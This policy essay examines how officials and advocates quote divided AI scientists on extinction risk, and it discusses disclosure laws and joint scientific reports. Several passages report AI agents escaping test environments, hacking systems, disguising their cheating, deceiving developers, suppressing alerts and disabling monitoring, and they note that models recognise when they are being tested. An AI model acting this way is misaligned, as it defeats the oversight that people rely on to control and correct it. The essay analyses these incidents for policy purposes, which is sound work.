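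The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, also wanted to ban superintelligence. The day after the report came out, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's proposal. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Sobel was pursuing the documented harms through his committee and the disputed danger of superintelligence through a separate bill, perhaps because members of different parties can more easily agree on the documented harms.

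The House of Commons business committee, whose members came from three parties, went further on frontier models in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The committee pointed to AI agents that had escaped test environments and accessed government systems. It also listed protections missing from British law, including mandatory incident reporting, a power to stop dangerous AI and stronger safeguards before an irreversible release.

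### Uncertainty, permission or hedge

The government responses of autumn 2026 can be grouped by which interpretation of the scientists' disagreement they fit best, but other factors explain most of them at least as well.

| Response | Words that justify the label | Closest reading | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Democrat on Coxon | "I think he's wrong", but Congress needs "a better handle" on AI | Permission, then uncertainty | Limited staff time |
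| Emil Michael | "doom loop" | Permission | Military adoption and the dispute with Anthropic |
| Trump, September | "HOAX" | Permission | Party and China |
| Andy Kim, senior Democrat at the 30 September hearing | Policymakers do not know the full scale of incidents (paraphrase) | Uncertainty | AI incidents |
| Hawley | "if you break it, you pay for it" | Hedge | AI incidents |
| Ernst | "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause" | Hedge, without a slowdown | China |
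| Sanders | "extraordinary dangers" | Stronger than a hedge | AI incidents |
| Bessent | "they should slow down" | Hedge, left to companies | China |
| Sobel, for the human rights committee | "hard to accurately predict" | Hedge | Documented harms |
| Commons business committee | AI is "advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks" | Hedge | AI incidents |

The word "permission" only loosely fits Trump, Michael and the anonymous Democrat. All three rejected the warning, but none is reported to have used scientists' disagreement as a reason for the government not to act, and they did not cite LeCun or Ng. An official who already thinks the danger is imaginary doesn't need scientists to disagree, although their disagreement makes that view easier to defend.

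Party affiliation explains the president's language and Republican leaders' decisions about what reached the floor, but it explains individual opinions less well. Hawley and Luna are Republicans, the lawmaker who dismissed Coxon is a Democrat, and Sanders agreed with Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, that Washington was moving too slowly (Barrett (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*).

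Rivalry with China is relevant mainly to proposals that would slow AI down. Peters could accept all of Hinton's warnings and still fear that a pause in one country would let another take the lead. That fear is a poor reason to oppose incident reports or liability for damage, which would do little to reduce American companies' lead.

The incidents changed what legislators could ask about. In 2023, Russell could describe a system breaking into other computers only as a possibility, but in 2026 Painter could give senators the number of agents that had done it. Even so, Congress was still quiet in early September, after the Hugging Face attack in July. Members began to react in large numbers only after Coxon's post, which gave them little information about the attack but reached millions of their voters.

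## Which scientists governments, companies and campaigners quote

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award but disagree about the danger of AI, so both supporters and opponents of strict laws can quote a winner. If almost the whole field agreed, politicians who rejected its view would have to rely on obscure dissenters or on experts in other subjects. President Trump and the Pentagon's Emil Michael dismissed the extinction warnings without citing a scientist, although either could have quoted a Turing Award winner.

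Selective citation means quoting only the experts who support a position already held. It is hard to prove, because an official whom Hinton has persuaded will also quote Hinton. The order of events sometimes helps tell the two apart. Bernie Sanders announced his bill to ban superintelligence before Hinton briefed senators, though Hinton's earlier warnings may have influenced Sanders.

Elections also change policy faster than scientists' views change. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) contrasts statements by two American vice presidents. In 2023, Kamala Harris told a summit in Britain that the United States wanted to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to humanity as a whole. Fifteen months later in Paris, JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. No survey found a comparable change among researchers.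 A department that served both administrations would have needed to quote different scientists to support each position.

### Governments and legislators

Republicans on a House subcommittee seem to have chosen their policy before they chose their witnesses. In September 2025 they held a hearing on whether federal law should override state AI laws, and the chair called it "perhaps the last" before members began work on a bill. Their three witnesses, from two think tanks and the University of Texas, all argued for overriding the states, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025). None was a famous AI scientist. The Republicans made their case without LeCun or Ng, as did Trump, who phoned the head of Nvidia.

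France gave the sceptics a more official role. When its government set up a commission on AI in September 2023, it appointed LeCun, who then worked for Meta, and Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral. Bengio, who was born in Paris, was not a member.

The British government now favours international rules, and it relies mainly on its own scientists. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned of "a dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human control. The government's AI Security Institute had advised him that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), also names Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, whom Burnham had questioned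 about their companies' research. It leaves out Hassabis's Nobel Prize and gives both men's company posts, so readers can see that they have a commercial interest. But it names no independent academic and nobody who doubts the danger.

British legislators sometimes rely on campaigners when choosing which scientists to quote. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, opened a debate on superintelligence in January 2026 by thanking the campaign group ControlAI for help with his speech (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026)). Westminster Brief records that he then quoted the 2023 extinction statement and attributed it to "Nobel Prize winners, leading AI scientists and CEOs of AI companies". The attribution is accurate, but listeners would not learn from it that other leading scientists had rejected the statement.

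Chinese official media have quoted both sides. After the attack on Hugging Face, the website of the Communist Party journal Qiushi published a commentary, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (钟言, 2026), that reported Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that people completely lose control of AI. It also reported LeCun's reply that people who fear a takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. The commentary sided with Hinton, citing a growing number of "views" without saying who held them, and criticised both Europe's strict rules and America's reliance on the market. Hinton's warning therefore supported the middle course that China says it is following between the two.

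When Qiushi itself warned in November that AI might threaten human survival, the passage cited no scientist (青原 (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*). In January, the People's Daily chose a Chinese scientist, Zeng Yi, for a conversation about superintelligence, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026). It introduced him by his posts at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and at a Beijing institute for AI safety.

### Godfathers, laureates and textbook authors

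When advocates quote a scientist, they usually mention an honour the scientist has received. In the table, Senator Scott Wiener's office is defending SB 1047 after the veto. The campaign group PauseAI is warning of catastrophe, as is If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

| Who quoted whom | Description | What the description left out |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Scott Wiener's office on Hinton and Bengio | "the top two most cited AI researchers of all time" | LeCun, who shared their Turing Award, opposed the bill |
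| If Anyone Builds It on Bengio | "Turing Award recipient (with Hinton and Yann LeCun)" | LeCun thinks the danger is negligible |
| PauseAI on Russell | "author of the standard textbook used in over 1,500 universities worldwide" | Authors of other standard works may disagree |
| 钟言 on LeCun | Former chief AI scientist at Meta | His Turing Award, although Hinton gets his Nobel |

These descriptions are true, but similar honours can be cited for scientists on either side. *'Godfather of AI' warns humanity could be 'toast'* (Burne, 2026) used Hinton's best-known label while European leaders were debating regulation, and Forlini's headline used the same label for LeCun when he said he had no concerns.

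Companies and investors also rely on the authority of academics. The letter from founders and investors asking Newsom to veto SB 1047 listed academics first, and LeCun signed it without mentioning Meta. California's chamber of commerce promoted Li's objections as those of the "Godmother of AI".

People quote Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate inconsistently. 钟言's commentary applies it to loss of control, while The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* applies it to human extinction within three decades. In 张 (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, Nicolas Miailhe of the advocacy group AI Safety Connect attributes a "20% risk" to the field's founding figures, including Hinton and Bengio. He leaves out the lower end of Hinton's range and does not name LeCun. Hinton said in September 2026 that experts are guessing at the odds, according to Wood (2026), *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow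 artificial intelligence*.

### What researchers have counted

No published count shows how often governments, companies and campaigners quote worried or sceptical AI scientists. The closest study, the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, looked at news coverage before the present dispute. Researchers searched 114 news outlets, from 1980 to September 2019, for the names of the 150 most cited academic AI experts in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States.

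The ten most mentioned experts received 77% of the news mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States, while more than half of the 300 experts received none. Experts with industry ties were 16% of the sample and got 65% of the mentions, but 18% of the academic citations. The study found no statistically significant link between how often other academics cited an expert and how often the news mentioned them.

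Companies' publicity departments may partly explain why a few scientists dominate coverage, though companies also hire academics who are already famous. Journalists gave a simpler explanation, saying that they return to people who speak well and answer quickly, and that some reuse quotations from other outlets. A few names can therefore dominate coverage without anybody choosing them for their opinions.

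In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) later found a similar reliance on industry. In a sample of New York Times coverage from January to March 2024, 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Reporters called industry insiders "AI experts", while one article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Barakat does not say how many articles were in the sample, so it is hard to tell how precise the 67% is.

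Industry also supplies a growing share of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 131 witnesses in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Between the Congress of 2017–18 and the one that began in 2025, industry's share rose from 13% to 37% and academia's fell from 26% to 15%, or about 15 of the witnesses in 2025. A witness's sector doesn't reveal their opinion, since Amodei and LeCun would both have counted as industry in 2023. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined what 21 witnesses said in six Senate hearings, but it sorted their statements by theme to study industry influence and did not track whom they cited.

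### How to tell selection from chance

A useful count would start with a fixed list of eminent scientists. Researchers who had not seen the policy documents would use each scientist's public statements to classify their view of the danger. Other researchers would then record every passage in which an official, company or campaigner named someone on the list, along with any honour, employer or opponent mentioned.

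Suppose 50 of 100 listed scientists are worried, and a ministry names ten different people from the list, all of them worried. If the ministry had chosen at random, the chance of this would be about 1 in 1,700. Repeated quotations of the same person should count once, because a speechwriter who knows Hinton's name may reuse it.

Even if chance doesn't explain the ministry's choice of scientists, it may have heard both sides and found the worried scientists more convincing. A change of government would provide a better test. Suppose 40 of the 50 scientists a department named before an election were worried, compared with only 10 of the 50 it named afterwards, while surveys of the field stayed the same. The department would probably have been choosing experts who agreed with its policy. If it had begun quoting different scientists months before its policy changed, persuasion would be more likely.

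Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all hold the Turing Award, so comparing passages about them can test whether officials mention the prize more often when a laureate agrees with them. If, for example, officials mentioned it in 45 of 50 passages about a laureate who agrees with them but in only 20 of 50 about one who does not, the gap would be hard to explain by habit.

Existing databases would miss much of the evidence. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) found that Overton, which tracks references in policy documents, identifies relatively few references in documents from China and Japan. Government documents are also less likely than those of other organisations to cite academic research. A search for formal references would miss Lord Fairfax's mention of "Nobel Prize winners", so finding such mentions would require reading the speeches.

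The count should also record each expert's field. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish opinion articles, found that computer scientists were the largest group of academic authors but wrote none of the pieces on long-term risk. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers wrote most of those. A Swedish politician who quoted the press on extinction was therefore probably quoting someone from outside computer science.

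### The right to call one's own witnesses

Advocates can fairly reply that nobody expects campaigners to make the other side's case. Courts let each party choose its witnesses, and a press release is too short to survey the field. This is a good defence of a group that quotes Hinton for his argument about subgoals, because readers can judge the argument for themselves.

Quoting selected scientists is harder to defend when the quotation is supposed to show what scientists in general think. *If Anyone Builds It* collected estimates from people who had all signed the extinction statement, then presented them as "experts throughout the field" reporting an emergency. PauseAI similarly wrote of a "growing consensus" and quoted Russell's claim that eight out of ten top AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence to lead to a loss of control. Whether that is true depends on who counts as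 a top researcher. The six scientists who took sides on SB 1047 split three to three.

The comparison with courts also supports stricter rules than advocates may want. Opposing lawyers can cross-examine a witness, and the judge hears both sides. In English civil cases, an expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the party paying them. If opinion in the field is divided, the expert must summarise the range of views and explain their own.

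Campaigners and companies have no such duty, and imposing one on them would restrict political speech. Governments do, because they make the decision as well as argue for it, and they have staff who can find out what other scientists think. Legislators are somewhere in between. The senators who ran the 2023 AI forums accepted a similar principle when they invited more than 150 experts to "challenge each other's perspectives", in the words of Senator Schumer's office, but they held the forums in private.

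### Reporting the whole spread

The English court rule would be easy to adapt for government advisers. A department that quoted Hinton's estimate would add, in two sentences, the median estimate from a large survey of AI researchers (5%), LeCun's view that the danger is negligible, and where each man works.

Officials could still choose whichever survey suited them, because the median depends heavily on who answers. As a solution, the political scientist Debra Javeline proposed in *How Policymakers Can Get a Rigorous Assessment of Scientific Opinion* (2013) that researchers define the relevant experts by an objective rule, ask them standard questions and repeat the survey as evidence accumulates. She and her colleagues tried this on a plan to move endangered species to cooler regions. They surveyed 2,329 biologists who had published in the top quarter of ecology journals in the previous five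 years, and learned under what conditions the biologists thought such moves might work.

Javeline worried mainly about politicians who pretend that scientists are divided. A survey would confirm that AI researchers really are divided, and a government reluctant to act could use that as an excuse. But the government would also have to report that many researchers give the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance, and it is much harder to dismiss all of them than a single laureate who is alarmed.

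Bommasani suggests that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, hold debates on disputed questions and survey the community before and after the conference. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024, so the organisers could reach far more researchers than any hearing. He admits that the conference depends heavily on industry money, but thinks it can manage the conflict of interest as it does when reviewing papers. He would begin with technical questions, such as which safety tests to trust, and avoid asking whether governments should regulate. Officials would get better advice on how to write a rule, but they would not learn how widely researchers' opinions about extinction vary unless the organisers added that question.

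Price wants national academies and leading journals to step in when prominent people make basic mistakes about risk. An academy could correct a minister who treated disagreement as proof of safety, or a campaigner who called a selected list of scientists a consensus. It would find it harder to say who is right about the danger, because its own members may disagree.

With any of these methods, publishing the experts' affiliations would let readers check for a tilt towards companies or safety groups. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists each author's affiliation, and these range from Princeton University to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

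Journalists can show disagreement easily by asking a few experts. The Conversation introduced Hinton as the "godfather of AI", then asked five other experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no. Even if the editors had picked the five at random, that result would be compatible with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of all experts saying no.

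## Disclosure laws as an answer to divided experts

A transparency mandate legally requires AI developers to disclose safety plans, test results or incidents. Legislators whose advisers disagree can vote for one without deciding whether Hinton or LeCun is right. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state's approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later rules without halting the technology's development. The law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, so there is nearly a year of experience to judge it by.

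### What the governor's advisers concluded

Li, Cuéllar and Chayes delivered their report in June 2025, nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked them for advice. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote it for them, acknowledged the split, writing "Experts disagree on the probability". They added that California had to develop an approach anyway, but did not endorse any bill.

The advisers followed the international safety report in dividing the risks into two groups. Scams, biased decisions and privacy violations had already done clear harm. The evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was growing but inconclusive, and experts read it so differently that some expected harm to society within months and others expected none for decades. The advisers therefore recommended policies that generate evidence.

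The advisers also accepted a broader range of evidence than Newsom's veto message had, including simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons, reasoning that people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. This broader view was a noticeable shift for Li and Bommasani, who had both signed the stricter 2024 proposal. The advisers saw the tobacco and oil industries' secrecy as a warning, so they wanted the state to use AI companies' expertise but have outsiders check the companies' claims, an approach they called "trust but verify".

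The final version of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June, noted that the evidence had grown stronger since the March draft, both on loss of control and on AI's ability to help novices who want weapons of mass destruction.

### What entered the law

Senator Wiener amended SB 53 the next month to incorporate the advisers' findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law sets no standards for how they manage these risks, as a California Assembly analysis noted. A company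 may therefore publish a weak plan, although it must follow the plan it publishes.

Large developers also publish a report with each new frontier model. Every three months or so, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. All frontier developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it threatens someone's life.

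The final law included the advisers' recommendations on disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers in some form, but not their recommendation on independent assessment. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

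Late amendments also narrowed the protection for whistleblowers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, but not contractors or former employees. It would therefore not have helped Jacob Coxon, who spoke after leaving Anthropic.

The table compares SB 53 with the bill Newsom vetoed and with the recommendations he released in November 2026.

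| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since 2026) | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | The company's own published plan | Baseline standards set by the state |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release | The state can order an emergency shutdown |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Companies must demonstrate it |
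| Outside audits | Every year | None | During training, development and deployment |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 48 hours for critical incidents |

Dropping the stricter duties brought some former opponents together. Li and Bengio, who had taken opposite sides on SB 1047, both spoke in favour of SB 53. Bengio and Narayanan had both reviewed a draft of the advisers' report, though this does not mean they endorsed it. Ng still opposed state laws of this kind. In mid-2025 he complained in his newsletter that a similar New York bill made unreasonable demands on developers, and he regretted that Congress had dropped a plan to stop the states from regulating AI.

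### New York, Europe and Washington

New York's governor signed that bill, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since passed its own law, and all three states rely on published safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

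The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more demanding. Signing is voluntary, but the code sets out how to meet duties that the AI Act makes compulsory, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. Signatories must assess their most capable models for four risks, including loss of control, and decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Bengio helped lead the drafting, and Meta, where LeCun then worked, refused to sign.

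The federal government has tried twice to block the state laws. When the California report came out, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, according to Government Technology's *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study*. The Senate later removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. California was still expanding its rules in November 2026, when Newsom asked Congress to adopt the state's framework or at least treat it as a minimum standard, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

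### What companies have disclosed

Much of the information produced under SB 53 never becomes public. Companies submit both their incident reports and their summaries of internal risk confidentially, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the reporting page of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). From 2027, the office will publish an annual summary of incidents in anonymised, aggregate form. State officials may therefore have information that would interest Hinton and LeCun but that neither scientist can use.

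The published documents have gaps too. In May 2026, OpenAI issued a framework that promised to assess each new model for the same four risks as the European code. Each model would be placed in one of three tiers for each risk, and each tier would have different safeguards. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released three models without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking that law.

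OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had rated its GPT-6 Astra model under an older internal framework, placing it in the highest category for cyberattacks. The Midas Project objected that this framework does not assess loss of control. If so, OpenAI's rating left out the risk on which the scientists disagree most. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is unlikely to worry a company of OpenAI's size.

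The law also did not cover the year's most important incident, the attack on Hugging Face. State officials said the attack did not meet the threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The agents did try to disguise their cheating, but a model's deception of its developer to get around safety controls counts only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. SB 1047 probably would have covered the attack, because its broader definition included models that acted on their own in ways that made critical harm more likely. Wiener now thinks the narrower law was a mistake.

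The public learned about the attack because OpenAI announced it on 21 July, and later details came from Hugging Face, journalists and METR's investigation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, tried to learn more through subpoenas. He sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of answering them with "a smattering of publicly available information" while withholding the full list of incidents it knew about (CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026)). OpenAI says it has been transparent and has worked constructively with his office. If Bonta's accusation is true, a company can withhold evidence even from an official with legal power to demand it, and requiring companies to publish general plans will not bring that evidence to light.

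### One attack, two explanations

LeCun, who blamed poor engineering, said many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity, Constantin reported. Kokotajlo told senators the same week that the agents had apparently been through some alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests, yet knowingly went beyond their task. He feared that the industry would apply "duct tape" to such problems and think it had solved them. At the same hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the incidents "our warning shots", according to Liu.

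Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit shows that LeCun's explanation does not have to lead to a relaxed policy, because carelessness is a better basis for a lawsuit than a new and mysterious danger. Bonta also dismissed "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI, and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that he wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits it made from them.

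OpenAI answered that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. This is a reasonable legal defence. It also makes one company's carelessness a less complete explanation of the problem, though LeCun could reply that the whole industry is careless.

More information about this attack may never settle the argument, because a break-in was likely whether poor engineering is the whole problem or the agents' own behaviour is dangerous. Suppose an official thinks these two explanations are equally likely, and puts the chance of a break-in at 80% under the first and 90% under the second. Learning that the break-in happened raises the probability of the second explanation only from 50% to 53%.

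An escape from a test environment that independent experts had already approved would be much stronger evidence. The official might give that a 10% chance within a year if LeCun is right and a 60% chance if Kokotajlo is. Starting again from even odds, one such escape would raise the probability of Kokotajlo's explanation to 86%, and a year without one would lower it to 31%. The official would therefore learn very little from a yearly total of incidents, and more from reports that record who had approved the environment, whether the monitors were on, and whether earlier repairs had held.

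So far, disclosure has changed policy more than scientists' views. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to work out how to require a "kill switch", which had been part of the bill he vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In the autumn, Hinton and LeCun still disagreed as much as before.

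*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, defends the law as a critical first step but accepts that the state needs fuller incident reports and better ways to evaluate models. Its 13 writers are not neutral judges, because they include Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic, and Scott Singer, a lead writer of the 2025 report.

### Rules that name their evidence in advance

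A legislature could go further and specify what evidence would trigger stricter duties. AI companies already do something similar. Google, for example, defines a "critical capability level" for cyberattacks as the point where a model could cut the cost of a high-impact attack to a tenth or less. It also sets an earlier alert threshold, which is meant to give the company time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches the critical level. Bommasani and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold.

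Under SB 53, companies choose these triggers themselves. The state can fine a company for breaking its own rules, so a vague promise is legally safer than a precise one, and the law may discourage the most informative commitments. A trigger written by the legislature would avoid this.

Scientists who disagree about the danger could support the same trigger for regulation for opposite reasons. Suppose a licensing rule would cost 50 units and take effect only if agents escaped from an approved environment. A sceptic who puts the chance of an escape at 2% expects the rule to cost 1 unit on average, compared with 50 if it began today. A worried scientist who puts the chance at 60% thinks the rule will probably take effect. They would still have to agree on what counts as an escape, but that is a much narrower question than whether AI will end humanity.

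The triggers should be able to relax the rules as well, or sceptics would have little to gain from them. These three are illustrations:

| What independent auditors find | What the law then does | Whose view it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes from an approved test environment | The developer needs permission to test similar agents | LeCun's |
| Agents switch off monitoring during ordinary work inside a company | Outside monitors move in | LeCun's, to a lesser degree |
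| Agents become much more capable, but none escapes from an approved environment for three years | Reporting duties shrink | Hinton's and Kokotajlo's |

The second trigger has already occurred. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If a law passed in 2025 had contained this trigger, outside monitors could have been at work within weeks. Instead, the news became another item in the attorney general's complaint.

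Unlike disclosure alone, triggers commit people to a prediction before they know the result. LeCun and Hinton had made no such commitment before the attack on Hugging Face. If both had publicly accepted the first row of the table, LeCun would be under pressure to explain any change to his test after an escape, and Hinton would be under the same pressure after three years without one.

The main weakness of this approach is that the danger is hard to measure. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so Kokotajlo expects that good behaviour in tests will soon reveal almost nothing. A company that fears triggering the stricter duty also has a reason not to look for evidence of danger. The law could address both problems by applying that duty whenever auditors cannot rule out the danger, but this would shift much of the burden back to the developers whom sceptics want to protect.

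Auditors have to be independent for any of this to work. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so the labs will keep working with them. Newsom's panel responded by recommending that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

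The panel also recommended a power to cap recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If officials can use that power at their discretion, scientists will give them conflicting advice about when to do so. Legislators could instead tie the cap to a published figure, such as the computing power a company uses to automate its own research, which the panel wants companies to disclose. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers when he takes office in January.

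## Joint scientific reports meant to bridge the disagreement

Legislators can tie stricter rules to evidence, but someone still has to judge when that evidence exists. One option is for scientists who disagree to write a joint report on what they know and where they differ. Governments asked for such a report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and the UN set up a second effort in 2025. Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second, so sceptics have some reason to doubt that either is neutral.

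### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* has had three editions, an interim one in May 2024 and full ones in January 2025 and February 2026. The British government commissioned the report, and the UK AI Security Institute provides its secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

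Bengio leads a writing team of more than 30 people. The 2026 writers mostly came from universities, think tanks and organisations that test AI, and none listed an AI company as an employer. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior advisers, to companies and civil society groups, and to a panel nominated by 29 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN.

The writers decide which comments to accept, so governments can comment on the report but cannot veto its contents. Bengio and colleagues write that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or any government. A minister who quotes a sentence from it therefore cannot be sure which contributors would defend it.

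The United States had a nominee on the panel for the first two editions. American officials commented on drafts of the third but declined to back it. It is unclear whether they objected to the content or were withdrawing from international agreements in general.

### How the wording on loss of control changed

The interim edition of Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) reported no consensus on how likely loss of control was or when it might happen. It attributed the disagreement to researchers' different expectations about how fast AI would improve, what precautions society would take and how well those precautions would work.

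Eight months later, the first full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) found experts divided over the risk of losing control of AI in the next several years. "Some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur", and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm could be severe.

The 2026 edition describes only two groups. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The passage cites six works for the first view and four for the second, but doesn't estimate how many experts hold either. The report no longer mentions the middle group, although that group's view is closest to the typical answer in surveys of researchers.

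The passage concludes that loss of control is "a risk with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". That is close to Bengio's position. LeCun would presumably reject it, because he doesn't think the likelihood is uncertain. The sentence presents a disagreement between confident experts as uncertainty they all share, although an official who cannot tell which expert is right can reasonably treat the likelihood as uncertain.

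The interim edition has a page for "Differing views", where members of the government-nominated panel who still disagreed with the near-final text could have their objections printed. Only Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, did so. He found the general tone "excessively negative" and feared readers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He also thought the lack of attention to human rights assessments was a significant omission. He did not challenge the report's claims about the likelihood of loss of control. The contents lists of the two later editions include no such page, so readers cannot tell whether the panel had come to agree or had lost the chance to object.

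### Three ways to write up a dispute

Suppose 20 experts have to advise a minister on the chance that people lose control of AI by 2050. Twelve put it near 5%, five below 0.1% and three above 30%. They could write up their disagreement in three ways.

| Method | What the minister might read | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| State only what all accept | AI systems need better monitoring | Three of the 20 see a chance above 30% |
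| Give the range with reasons | Estimates run from below 0.1% to above 30%, depending mainly on whether monitoring can keep up with AI | Most of the experts are near 5% |
| Report a majority and minorities | Twelve say about 5%, five say less and three say more | Why they disagree, and who chose the 20 |

A statement everyone accepts is hard to attack, and it is enough for a minister deciding whether to fund monitoring, but it gives little help with a decision about licensing. Requiring everyone to agree also lets the most reluctant member decide how much the experts can say.

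The minister can use the range and the reasons given for it to decide what to investigate, in this case whether monitoring works on more capable systems. But presenting the range this way makes both ends look equally well supported.

A count shows how much support each view has, but it depends on who chose the experts. If the organisers had invited four more sceptics, the twelve would be half of 24 and no longer a majority, even though the evidence was the same.

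A report could avoid most of these problems by drawing the range of views and the reasons for them from its own contributors, and using a survey of the wider field, whose respondents the chair did not choose, to measure how common each view is. Showing the full range may also help officials use the advice, as the experiment with climate negotiators suggested.

### Singapore, the International Dialogues and the United Nations

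The Singapore Consensus avoids much of the dispute by focusing on what to study instead of how large the danger is. It grew out of a meeting of more than 100 researchers in April 2025. The latest edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), lists methods for assessing loss-of-control risk alongside ordinary system tests. Someone who finds loss of control implausible could still want a reliable way to measure the risk. But a finance minister who knows that researchers agree a subject deserves study still does not know how much to spend on it.

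The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are closer to advocacy. They bring senior Western and Chinese scientists together to reduce extreme risks, with meetings so far in Oxford, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. Hinton attended the Shanghai meeting in July 2025 with Andrew Yao, a Chinese Turing Award winner.

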